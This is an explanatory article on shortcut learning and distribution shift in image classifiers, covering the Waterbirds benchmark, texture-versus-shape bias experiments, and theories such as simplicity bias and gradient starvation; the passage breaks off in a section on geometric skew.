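# Shortcut learning and failures under distribution shift in deep learning

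## What are shortcuts and distribution shift?

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine-learning model relies on a rule that its developers did not intend. The rule gives the right answers on the training data, and on test data of the same kind, but stops working when conditions change. For instance, an image classifier that recognises cows by the grass under them does well on photographs of cows in pastures but badly on photographs of cows elsewhere. Distribution shift is such a change, a difference between the data that developers train a model on and the data that people later use it on. The two topics belong together because a shortcut does no visible harm until the data shift. Most of the research concerns deep neural networks, models with many layers of adjustable numbers (parameters), and much of it concerns images, where the examples are easiest to see.

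### Classifiers, test sets and ordinary training

A classifier is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a photograph, and returns a label *y*, such as "cow". Nobody writes the function by hand. Developers collect *n* examples with known labels and choose a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the classifier's output departs from the true label. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the average loss as small as possible:

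$$\min_f \; \frac{\ell(f(x_1), y_1) + \ell(f(x_2), y_2) + \dots + \ell(f(x_n), y_n)}{n}$$

This procedure is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It is "empirical" because the average is taken over the available examples rather than all possible ones. ERM is ordinary training, and it is the baseline for every method designed to counter shortcuts. The formula contains only inputs and labels, so no term specifies which property of the photograph should determine the label.

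A large network can memorise its training examples, so developers check it on a held-out test set, usually by splitting the collected data at random and training on only one part. Both parts then come from the same distribution. Test data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID), and data from a different source are called out-of-distribution (OOD). An ID test exposes memorisation but not shortcuts, because any regularity that the collection process introduced appears in both parts, and a rule that exploits it scores well on both.

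Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than random guessing when location no longer matched shape, because it had learned to use location instead of shape. At least three rules fit the original pictures, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. More tests on pictures from the same distribution could not distinguish these rules, whereas a test with randomised sizes rules out pixel counting.

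Their definition of a shortcut follows from the toy problem. Only some decision rules fit the training data, and only some of those also perform well on an ID test. Of the rules that do both, those that also work on OOD data are intended solutions, and those that fail on it are shortcuts, or "decision rules that perform well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer". Because the definition depends only on test results, a model can use a shortcut for years without anyone noticing if nobody runs the right OOD test.

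A core feature, such as the bird itself in a picture of a bird, determines the label wherever the data come from. A spurious feature correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. The usual example is the background, but surface texture can also be spurious. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo et al., 2024) distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a fact about the data, from a shortcut, which appears only when a model bases its decisions on that correlation.

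### A worked example

Suppose a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training photographs are split evenly between the two, and the background (water or land) matches the bird in 95% of them. A rule based on the bird itself is right 90% of the time, since some birds are small, half hidden or hard to identify. ERM minimises average error, so of these two rules it selects the background rule, which makes 50 errors per 1,000 training images rather than 100.

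In this example, combining both cues would not make a learner more accurate than using the background alone. If the two cues err independently, they disagree in 14% of images. The background is right and the bird cue wrong in 0.95 × 0.10 = 9.5% of all images, and the reverse holds in 0.05 × 0.90 = 4.5%. The background is therefore right in about two-thirds of the images where the cues conflict. The most accurate rule on the training data is to always follow the background and ignore the bird, which makes it the correct solution to the problem the developers actually posed.

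Then the photographs start to come from somewhere else.

| Images in which background matches bird | Accuracy of background rule | Accuracy of bird rule |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (training data and ID test) | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |
| 5% | 5% | 90% |

At 50% agreement, the background carries no information and the background rule does no better than chance. At 5%, it is right only 5% of the time. The bird rule is better wherever agreement drops below 90%, even though the background rule would have scored higher on an ID test.

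In real cases, networks combine cues rather than choosing one, and they usually recognize the object itself somewhat less well in a new place too. The arithmetic also covers only the case in which the spurious feature is the better predictor. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, notes that networks can come to over-rely on a feature that predicts *less* well than the core one if it is easier to learn.

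### Kinds of distribution shift

A dataset is a sample from a joint distribution p(x, y) of inputs and labels, which factors into p(x), how often each input occurs, and p(y | x), how labels depend on inputs. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) classifies distribution shifts by which part changes. In covariate shift, p(x) changes to q(x) while p(y | x) stays the same, as when a wildlife project buys new cameras. In subpopulation shift, the data come from groups whose individual distributions stay the same while their proportions change from α₁, α₂, … to β₁, β₂, …. In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same input should get a different label.

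Shortcuts fail when the link between one *feature* and the label changes. In the bird example, the shift changes how well the background alone predicts the label, but a person looking at the whole photograph would still give the same label. Researchers call this correlation shift. In diversity shift, by contrast, the test data come from a region of input space that training never covered (*Rethinking GA2Ms*, 2026). *OoD-Bench* (2021) compared existing OOD datasets on both kinds of shift and found that one or the other dominated in most of them, and that most methods for OOD generalisation did not do equally well on both.

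The categories overlap, and different papers divide them differently. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) uses three building blocks: attributes that correlate in training but not in testing, attribute values that are rare in training, and values that are absent from it. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts spurious correlation as one type of subpopulation shift. The bird example fits this classification because it has four groups (each kind of bird on each background), and moving from 95% agreement to 5% changes only their proportions.

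*WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, distinguishes domain generalisation from subpopulation shift. In domain generalisation, the model is tested on data from entirely different sources than it trained on, such as satellite images from new regions. In subpopulation shift, the training and test sources overlap but appear in different proportions. Shifts also differ in origin. Natural shifts occur in unmodified data, while researchers create synthetic shifts by altering data, for instance by adding noise to images.

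### Waterbirds, the standard laboratory case

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset that closely resembles the worked example. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of oceans and lakes or of bamboo and broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The group sizes, which *ExMap* (2024) lists, are very uneven:

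| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% |

A model that got every image in the two rare groups wrong could still score 95% on average. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest of the accuracies on the individual groups:

$$\text{worst-group accuracy}(f) = \min_{g} \text{Acc}_g(f)$$

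The test set needs enough rare cases to measure this, so Sagawa and colleagues built it with each kind of bird split equally between land and water backgrounds. They weighted each group by its share of the training data when computing the average, so the average is an in-distribution figure.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, by ERM. It classified essentially every training image correctly, including those from rare groups. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average but 60.0% on the worst group. When they stopped training after one pass through the data, average accuracy was still 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. There was also a large gap on a dataset of celebrity faces where few blond people are men. ERM classified hair colour there with 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

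The 60.0% figure varies between papers. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 70.8% for ERM on Waterbirds with the same type of network. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) reports 51.0%, compared with a published value of 72.6%, and attributes part of the gap to refitting only the network's last layer on features from a deliberately simple training set-up. A worst-group score therefore means little without an ERM baseline from the same set-up.

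The few exceptions in the training data matter a great deal, because without them nothing in the data favours the bird over the background. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) compares the usual version of the dataset, in which background and bird match in 95% of images, with one in which they always match. A model pretrained on images and captions, then trained further with ERM, had a worst-group accuracy of 73.9% on the first version and 18.7% on the second.

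The birds in Waterbirds images tend to be in the middle of the frame. In *$A^2$* (2026), a small pretrained network reached 32.4% worst-group accuracy with random crops and 78.7% with a centre crop. A method can therefore look robust on this benchmark partly because it discards the edges of the image, which would help much less with photographs where the subject isn't centred.

### From Clever Hans to cows on beaches

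The idea is older than neural networks. In early twentieth-century Germany, a horse named Hans appeared to do arithmetic. Careful examination showed that he was reading the faces of the people asking the questions and could not answer without seeing them. Geirhos and colleagues add a story, received by personal communication, about laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour but were in fact smelling the paint. In both cases the experimenters mistook success at a task for the ability they had in mind.

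In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a classifier to identify which of twelve popular image collections a picture came from. This should have been very difficult if the collections were fair samples of the visual world. The classifier was right 39% of the time, against 8% for chance, and its accuracy kept rising with more training data. Even with only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, accuracy was 61%, against 20% for chance. Side views were more common in one collection, and racing cars in another. They also trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. Average precision, a standard score for this kind of task, fell from 53.4% on a classifier's own collection to 27.5% on the others. These classifiers used hand-designed image features, so deep learning did not create the problem.

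*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) tested a commercial image tagger on three photographs of cows. The tagger labeled the one in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one on a beach, its top five labels included water, beach and seashore, but no animal. For the third, also by the sea, the closest it came was "mammal". Three photographs only illustrate the problem, but the paper's main experiment measured it with wildlife cameras, each fixed in one spot so that its background hardly changes. A network trained on images from some cameras misclassified 19% of animal images from those same locations and 41% from new ones, though the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered the error rates to 8% and 20%, but the rate at new locations rose from about 2.2 to 2.5 times the rate at familiar ones. The scenery around the animal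 therefore can't explain the whole gap, and lighting and the background left inside the crop presumably contributed too.

### Spurious for what purpose?

Some spurious correlations are accidents of data collection. Steinmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Other correlations also exist outside the dataset. Waterbirds do spend more time near water, and the background is spurious only because the model is meant to classify birds. If the task were to classify the bird's habitat, the background would be the core feature and the bird the spurious one. Wiles and colleagues make the same observation about coloured shapes. When colour and shape are correlated in training, a network that learns colour will generalise well if the label is colour and poorly if it is shape.

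In the stricter statistical sense, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) reviewed the literature and found very few papers that relied on this definition. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a person would not have used it, or because it did social harm. A correlation can be spurious in the statistical sense and still hold on new data. For example, the height of the tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, and neither causes the other, but Bell and Wang point out that a model predicting tides from moonlight might do reasonably well. Someone could still object to that model on one of the other grounds.

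## Do image classifiers recognise objects by texture rather than shape?

For most of the 2010s, the usual training set for image classifiers was ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Unlike Waterbirds, in which Sagawa and colleagues planted a spurious background, ImageNet contains no planted cue, so researchers had to find out by experiment which features ImageNet networks use. In 2018, experiments suggested that they relied on texture, the repeating surface pattern of fur, scales or brickwork, and texture bias became one of the best-known examples of a shortcut. Later work found that these older networks also depend heavily on short stretches of contour. It has also partly reduced the bias, and some recent models use the arrangement of an object's parts as well, on some tests nearly as well as people do.

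### The cue-conflict test

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small filters over an image and combines their outputs, layer by layer, over larger and larger areas. The usual account was that early layers detect edges, later layers assemble the edges into parts such as wheels, and the last layers recognise the whole car. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) supported this account, reporting that networks trained only to recognise objects in photographs became sensitive to the shape features that matter in human vision. BagNets, which are CNNs that can combine information only within small windows, did not fit it. With windows of 9 by 9 pixels, large enough to show fur but too small to show the shape of an animal, a BagNet still had the correct label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet images,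 compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested the two accounts in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first removed texture from the images. Four ImageNet CNNs did much worse than people on black silhouettes, and worse still on drawings that kept only the edges. But networks trained only on photographs may fail on drawings simply because they have never seen any, so this result could not show which account was right. The researchers needed fairly natural-looking images in which shape and texture indicated different objects.

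To make the test images, the researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten from each of 16 everyday categories, and 48 pictures of textures, such as a close-up of elephant skin or a mass of bottles. All four networks classified every picture correctly. The researchers then combined objects with textures using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the local patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images, including a cat with elephant skin. Participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing in the brain, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

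An answer can match the shape, the texture or neither. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among those that match one or the other:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

| | Shape answers | Texture answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
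| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

ResNet-50's top label for the cat with elephant skin was "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%, and none of its top three labels was a cat.

### Training on paintings

The bias could have come from the architecture or from the data. To find out which, Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet, in which every ImageNet photograph is repainted in the style of a painting chosen at random from 79,434. A lemur's outline still matches the label "lemur", but the brushwork no longer helps to predict the label. They used BagNets, which classify images from small patches, to confirm that the local cues had gone. The 9-pixel version's top-five accuracy fell from 70.0% on ImageNet to 10.0% when they trained and tested it on the stylised images.

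A ResNet-50 trained on the stylised images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on ordinary photographs. It reached 82.6% top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs without training on any, while the network trained on ordinary photographs reached only 16.4% on stylised images. Local patterns were enough to classify ImageNet images, and training favours whichever sufficient cue is easiest to learn.

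The stylised network's new bias came with lower accuracy on ordinary images. Its first guess was right on 60.2% of ImageNet images, compared with 76.1% for the standard network. Training on both sets and then briefly on ImageNet alone restored accuracy to 76.7% and raised a standard object-detection score from 70.7 to 75.1. The network trained only on stylised images was also more accurate than the standard one under noise, altered contrast and almost every other distortion in the study, with the exception of blur.

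Geirhos and colleagues attributed this robustness to shape, but later studies cast doubt on that explanation. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies which found that stylised training can improve robustness independently of shape bias, and that neither shape bias nor texture bias reliably predicts how well a model generalises. Training on more varied images may be enough to explain much of the benefit.

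### Silhouettes, outlines and scrambled parts

In the same year, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested networks with simpler pictures in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*. They filled 40 silhouettes with the texture of a different object and left the background blank. The first choice of VGG-19, a 19-layer CNN, matched the shape in 5 of the 40 and the texture in 4. Most of its first choices matched neither, so a preference for texture does not explain them. For an aeroplane filled with otter fur, its top three choices were "hatchet", "nail" and "hook", in that order.

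The result also depended on the type of object. VGG-19 gave the shape's label a higher probability than the texture's for 14 of 20 man-made objects but only 3 of 20 animals. One possible explanation is that texture is a better guide to animals than to furniture, since leopards nearly always have leopard fur but a sofa can have any upholstery. Baker and colleagues also considered whether the network uses small pieces of contour, which would help it tell a hammer from other tools by its claw but help less with animals, whose legs look much alike.

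Without texture, the networks did badly on some pictures and passably on others. Neither VGG-19 nor AlexNet put the right label first for any of 40 outline drawings, though people named them all easily. VGG-19 had the right label in its top five for 20 of 40 black silhouettes. When Baker and colleagues recoloured the same silhouettes white on black, the count fell to seven, so surface colour affected the result even without texture.

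Their last experiment tested contour fragments separately from overall shape, using two altered versions of six silhouettes that VGG-19 could classify. In one version they moved the parts around, which destroyed the overall shape but kept most of the local curves. VGG-19 still had the right label in its top five for five of the six, while people who saw the pictures for one second named only 23% of them. In the other version they kept the overall shape but gave its edge a sawtooth pattern. People named 92% of these and VGG-19 none, and its guesses included poodles and other curly-coated dogs. Six pictures is a very small sample, and placing the right label in the top five out of 1,000 is a more lenient standard than writing down a name. Scrambling the parts also cut the probability VGG-19 gave the correct label by a little more than half on average. Still, such a complete reversal is unlikely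 to be due to chance, and it suggests that the network was matching fragments and made little use of how they fit together.

Psychologists call sensitivity to the arrangement of parts configural processing. In 2022 Baker and Elder tested for it by cutting silhouettes across the middle, flipping the bottom half and rejoining the halves. According to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022), changes to training and architecture intended to make networks more brain-like did not produce configural processing. Elder speculated that to develop it, networks would have to learn a broader range of tasks than naming categories.

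### What the shape-bias score can and cannot show

The cue-conflict score measures which of two cues a network prefers, not how well it uses either. Suppose one network gives 200 shape answers and 50 texture answers to 1,000 conflict images, and another gives 500 and 300. The first has a shape bias of 80% and the second 62.5%, but the second recognised the shape two and a half times as often. Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez (2024) note in *Configural-Shape Representation in Deep Neural Networks* that a model with one correct shape answer and no other correct answers has a shape bias of 100%. A method can therefore raise the score by damaging a network's use of texture without improving its use of shape.

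Burgert and colleagues point out that the test images also favour texture. Style transfer applies the texture to the whole picture, including the background, so a CNN that pools local evidence from every position receives far more evidence for the elephant texture than for the cat shape. The "texture" also carries colours and bits of contour from its source image. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have biased those who were unsure towards shape.

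The objection about the background holds up when tested. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) ran 86 models on a version of the conflict images with the texture confined to the object. Shape-bias scores rose consistently. For ordinary networks, this masking raised the score by about as much as stylised training, which looked like a cure for texture bias in 2018, did on the original images.

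In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) rendered 100 computer models of objects, in ten categories, from twelve angles against black. They covered each view with 100 different textures, without using style transfer or painted backgrounds. They made 120,000 images with natural shading and another 120,000 without shading, in which only the outline conveyed the shape. On the unshaded images, five networks gave the shape's label 35% of the time and the texture's 27%. With shading, shape answers rose to about 46% and texture answers fell to 19%. Style transfer preserves shading imperfectly and silhouettes remove it, so earlier tests had probably understated how well networks use shape.

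On the flat images, texture accounted for 44% of an ordinary ResNet-50's matching answers, compared with 78% in the original test. Stylised training lowered the 44% only to 42%, and the large gain it gave in 2018 had almost disappeared. The two tests use different objects and categories, so their figures aren't strictly comparable.

The networks still differed from people. People told to name the shape were right 87% of the time on the flat images and 92% with shading. Cutler and colleagues gave the networks no such instruction, but this cannot explain the gap, because no network would have matched people on the flat images even if every texture answer had counted as a shape answer. Shading raised human accuracy from 85% to 94% for objects seen from unusual angles but made no significant difference for typical views, where people were already at 95%. Networks gained 12 percentage points on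 typical views and 8 on unusual ones. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while for networks it is another surface pattern.

They then trained one model further to classify by shape alone. Its accuracy on shaded images went from 62% to over 97%, even when they adjusted only the last layer and left everything beneath it fixed. The features needed to tell these shapes apart were already in the network, and ordinary training had given them too little weight in the final decision. (The test images showed the same 100 objects as the training images, so the figure says little about shapes the model had never met.)

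### Local shape rather than texture

Removing one cue at a time and measuring the drop in accuracy avoids forcing a choice between cues, which may be misleading. Burgert and colleagues tested twenty people and twelve models this way on 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3-by-3 grid leaves pieces about 75 pixels wide, large enough to hold a whole head or wheel, and a 6-by-6 grid leaves pieces about 37 pixels wide. To suppress texture, they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges. This time, people chose from a list of category names rather than icons. The table gives the share of original accuracy that each observer kept.

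| | 3-by-3 shuffle | 6-by-6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

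A vision transformer splits an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other patch. CLIP is a model trained to match images with their captions.

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and almost three-quarters when images were shuffled in small pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, and that the 2018 test made this look like a preference for texture. Baker and colleagues had proposed something similar based on their six silhouettes. Burgert and colleagues also attribute this dependence more to the training recipe than to the architecture, since a modern recipe more than doubled the accuracy that the same ResNet-50 retained under the finer shuffle. But MobileNetV3 and some other CNNs ranked near the bottom despite up-to-date training.

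The table makes the case against texture look stronger than it is, because the manipulations differ in strength. In the study's own measurements, made at almost the same settings, the smoothing filter left about half of an image's texture, while the 6-by-6 shuffle left less than a fifth of its shape. A network that relied equally on both would therefore lose more from the shuffle. Shuffling also creates false edges where the pieces meet. The results show that local shape matters a great deal to these networks, but they aren't precise enough to rank it against texture.

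The same method gave different results for other kinds of images. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied more on colour, and those trained on satellite and aerial images relied more on texture. Texture may well be the core feature of a wheat field seen from above, in which case relying on it is not a shortcut.

### Arrangement of parts

People kept 96.5% of their accuracy under the coarse shuffle, so photographs contain plenty of cues for recognising an object even when its parts are in the wrong places. The table therefore leaves open whether a model can use the arrangement of parts at all. Testing that requires images in which no other cue is useful.

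In 2024, Doshi and colleagues made a first attempt to measure how sensitive models are to the arrangement of parts, testing 92 models. Their index is high when a model's internal response to a picture stays the same after the picture is shifted, turned or resized but changes after it is scrambled. The index runs in practice from 0 to 1, and even trained models scored low. Training on stylised images raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 from 0.21 to 0.81 but the index only from 0.242 to 0.250. A model could therefore come close to the human shape-bias score and remain nearly as insensitive to the arrangement of parts as before.

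Most of those 92 models were CNNs. In 2025 Doshi and colleagues tested a wider range of models and devised a stricter test using visual anagrams. An image generator produces sixteen square pieces that form, say, a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A model gets credit for a pair only if it names both pictures correctly. With nine animals to choose from, guessing succeeds on 1.2% of pairs. A classifier that ignored the order of the pieces would give both pictures the same label and score zero, however well it used texture. Suppressing texture can't raise the score, which removes the main ambiguity of the cue-conflict test.

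The 86 models' scores covered almost the whole range. BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5%, so models probably can't pass by using the seams between pieces. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 16.7%. Of two vision transformers with the same size and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, the one trained on labelled images scored 23.6%, while SigLIP, trained on images with captions, scored 77.8%, which approaches the human level. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels or captions, also did well, and its medium-sized version scored 61.1%. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to fool the network, raised shape bias but not this score, and stylised training did little more to raise it.

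Doshi and colleagues traced the ability to the middle layers of DINOv2. The anagram score dropped sharply when they let each patch exchange information only with patches one or two steps away, but barely changed when they allowed exchanges only with distant patches. The low-scoring transformer depended less on distant patches, even though its architecture allows the same exchanges. *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) adds that high-scoring models retain information about each patch's position into their deeper layers. A transformer evidently learns to use long-range information only if its training encourages this, and training on ordinary labels does not. These comparisons cannot separate the effect of captions from that of the different, larger image collections used to train captioned models, because both change together.

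### Backgrounds

A classifier can also ignore shape by relying on the background instead of the object. Baker and colleagues cite work in which networks classified images better than chance after experimenters removed the object. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-9, a nine-category test of how much a model relies on the foreground object and how much on the background.

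Doshi and colleagues ran their 86 models on 4,050 of its images. Models with higher anagram scores relied more on the foreground, with a correlation of 0.76. The correlation for cue-conflict shape bias was only 0.32, which accounts for about a tenth of the variation between models. Knowing that a model has a high shape bias therefore helps very little in predicting whether it would recognise a cow on a beach. The anagram score also predicted accuracy on noisy images better than shape bias did (0.81 against 0.62). The models differ in many ways at once, so these correlations do not prove that better use of configuration causes the robustness.

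### What more data changed

Contour integration is the ability to join separate fragments of an outline into one form, as people do when they see an animal through foliage. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) measured this ability in 50 people and 1,038 networks. They reduced pictures of everyday objects in twelve categories to fragments, at nine levels ranging from 12% to 100% of the possible fragments. In one version the fragments were short lines that followed the contour, and in the other they were dots with no direction.

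People still chose the right category half of the time with only 35% of the fragments. Most networks tested without extra training barely exceeded the chance rate of 8.3%. Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore also fitted a simple read-out layer for each condition on 120 fragmented images. This is an easier test, because the network only has to contain the relevant information, but most networks still fell well short of people. The best predictor of success was the number of images a network had trained on (a correlation of 0.81), and architecture mattered comparatively little. Models trained on about five billion images began to approach human accuracy. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model for text and images, came close to human accuracy without any fitting.

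Like people, networks did better with lines than with dots, and the advantage grew with the amount of training data. When Lonnqvist and colleagues trained small networks directly on fragmented images, the networks' cue-conflict shape bias rose above that of the stylised ResNet-50, but their accuracy on full-colour pictures fell slightly. Stylised training had also raised shape bias without producing a better classifier overall.

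The same group has since described its results more pessimistically. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract with the same numbers of people and networks, states that all the networks performed far below human levels on fragmented images. That is true of the typical network, but it overstates the gap that the 2025 results showed for the largest ones, and it leaves out GPT-4o. The abstract also describes contour integration in networks as seemingly independent of their general ability to recognise objects. This is nearly the opposite of the claim in the 2025 paper's title, which was based on correlations that could not establish that one ability produces the other.

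A study published in *iScience* in September 2026 also reached a pessimistic conclusion. Biyu He's group at New York University independently altered the overall shape, internal parts and texture of pictures of cats, cars, corn cobs and other objects, and compared people with more than 200 networks. Voss (2026) reports in *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* that the networks consistently did worse than people when only global shape was available. Voss presents this as a structural limit that more data will not remove, but also says the paper's leading hypothesis is that the gap comes from how networks train on large passive datasets, which is a matter of training rather than structure. The gap fits the earlier experiments, but the claim that it can't be closed is much harder to reconcile with SigLIP's anagram score or GPT-4o's accuracy on broken contours.

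## Why does training favour shortcuts?

In the waterbird and landbird example, ordinary training led the model to rely on the background because the background predicted the label better than the bird did. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves that, similarly, some reliance on a spurious feature can lower a regression model's error on data from the same source as the training data.

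That explanation fails for most photographs, because people can recognise the animal without the scenery. Networks still use the background, even though a rule based on the animal alone would make almost no errors. Many rules fit such data about equally well, so an explanation must also cover which of them training finds. Networks are nearly always trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

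### Simplicity bias

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested whether networks rely on simple features over complex ones. They defined a feature's complexity as the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to separate the classes using that feature. A linear feature needs one piece, a threshold with one class on each side. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four thresholds.

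Shah and colleagues' main synthetic dataset had one linear feature and 49 five-band features, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. To find out which features a trained network used, they shuffled the values of one kind of feature across examples, which broke its link with the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others changed neither its accuracy nor its confidence. When they removed the linear feature from the data, the same kinds of network learned the bands and reached 100% accuracy, so the networks had not ignored the bands because they were too small or had too little data.

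They then weakened the simple feature so that it predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the other features, with seven bands each, still predicted it perfectly. The networks scored about 95% on test data and continued to ignore the bands. Minimising average error cannot explain this result, because using the bands would have given higher accuracy even in-distribution.

The same thing happened with images that had a handwritten zero or one above a photograph of a car or truck. Four standard image networks used only the digit, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when the vehicle was the only cue. Shah and colleagues also proved that this happens in a network with one hidden layer, on a dataset with one linear and one three-band feature.

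It is less clear how far this carries over to ordinary photographs. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out that earlier demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because "feature" is hard to define in other data. It is only a hypothesis that backgrounds are simpler than birds in the relevant sense, and ImageNet networks use several cues at once. Simplicity bias can also do harm without a shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) finds that it can widen the accuracy gap between groups of equal size when one group is harder for the model to learn.

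### Gradient starvation

Networks tend to learn simple features first, and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, can prevent them from learning complex ones afterwards. An example's margin, *m*, is how far the network's score favours the correct label. With two classes, the example's influence on the next update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.047 at 3 and 0.0025 at 6. Once the grass alone brings a picture of a cow to a margin of 6, the picture has about 200 times less influence than at a margin of 0 on anything else the network could learn from it, including the shape of the cow.

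*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect gradient starvation, and *Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave it a formal definition. Let s_i be the strength of feature *i* in the training data and z_j* the network's response to feature *j* at the end of training. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

so that strengthening one feature in the data weakens the final response to the other. The paper proves that this happens when two features of unequal strength occur in the same examples. The proof assumes a very wide network, whose output is nearly a linear function of its parameters.

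A small experiment shows the effect without that assumption. A network with 500 hidden units learned to separate two classes of points in a plane, and drew a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the researchers moved the points slightly, just enough for a vertical line to separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, other optimisers and standard regularisation (methods that discourage overly complex solutions) did not restore the curved boundary.

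*Gradient Starvation* compares the problem to learning chess from a book in which red arrows mark the best moves. Learning to follow the arrows does no harm in itself, but a network that has done so makes no more errors from which it could learn chess. The paper proposes spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs to limit how far any feature can raise the margins. A network trained this way on coloured digits still learned the colour, but with less confidence, and the shape of the digit could outweigh it. However, this test does not isolate starvation, because colour was also the better predictor. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, while deliberate label errors meant that shape could predict the label at most 75% of the time.

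### Geometric skew in numbers

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, studied tasks in which a linear rule on the core feature predicts the label perfectly, while the spurious feature is right only part of the time. Models trained in the ordinary way still relied on the spurious feature, and noise or complexity in the core feature could not explain why.

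For example, a classifier might receive two numbers for each picture of a cow or a camel. The core feature, x_core, is positive for cows and negative for camels. The background, x_bg, is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. The classifier computes w₁x_core + w₂x_bg and predicts "cow" if the result is positive. When a straight line can separate the training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy gradually approaches the maximum-margin line, which is the separating line farthest from its nearest training example.

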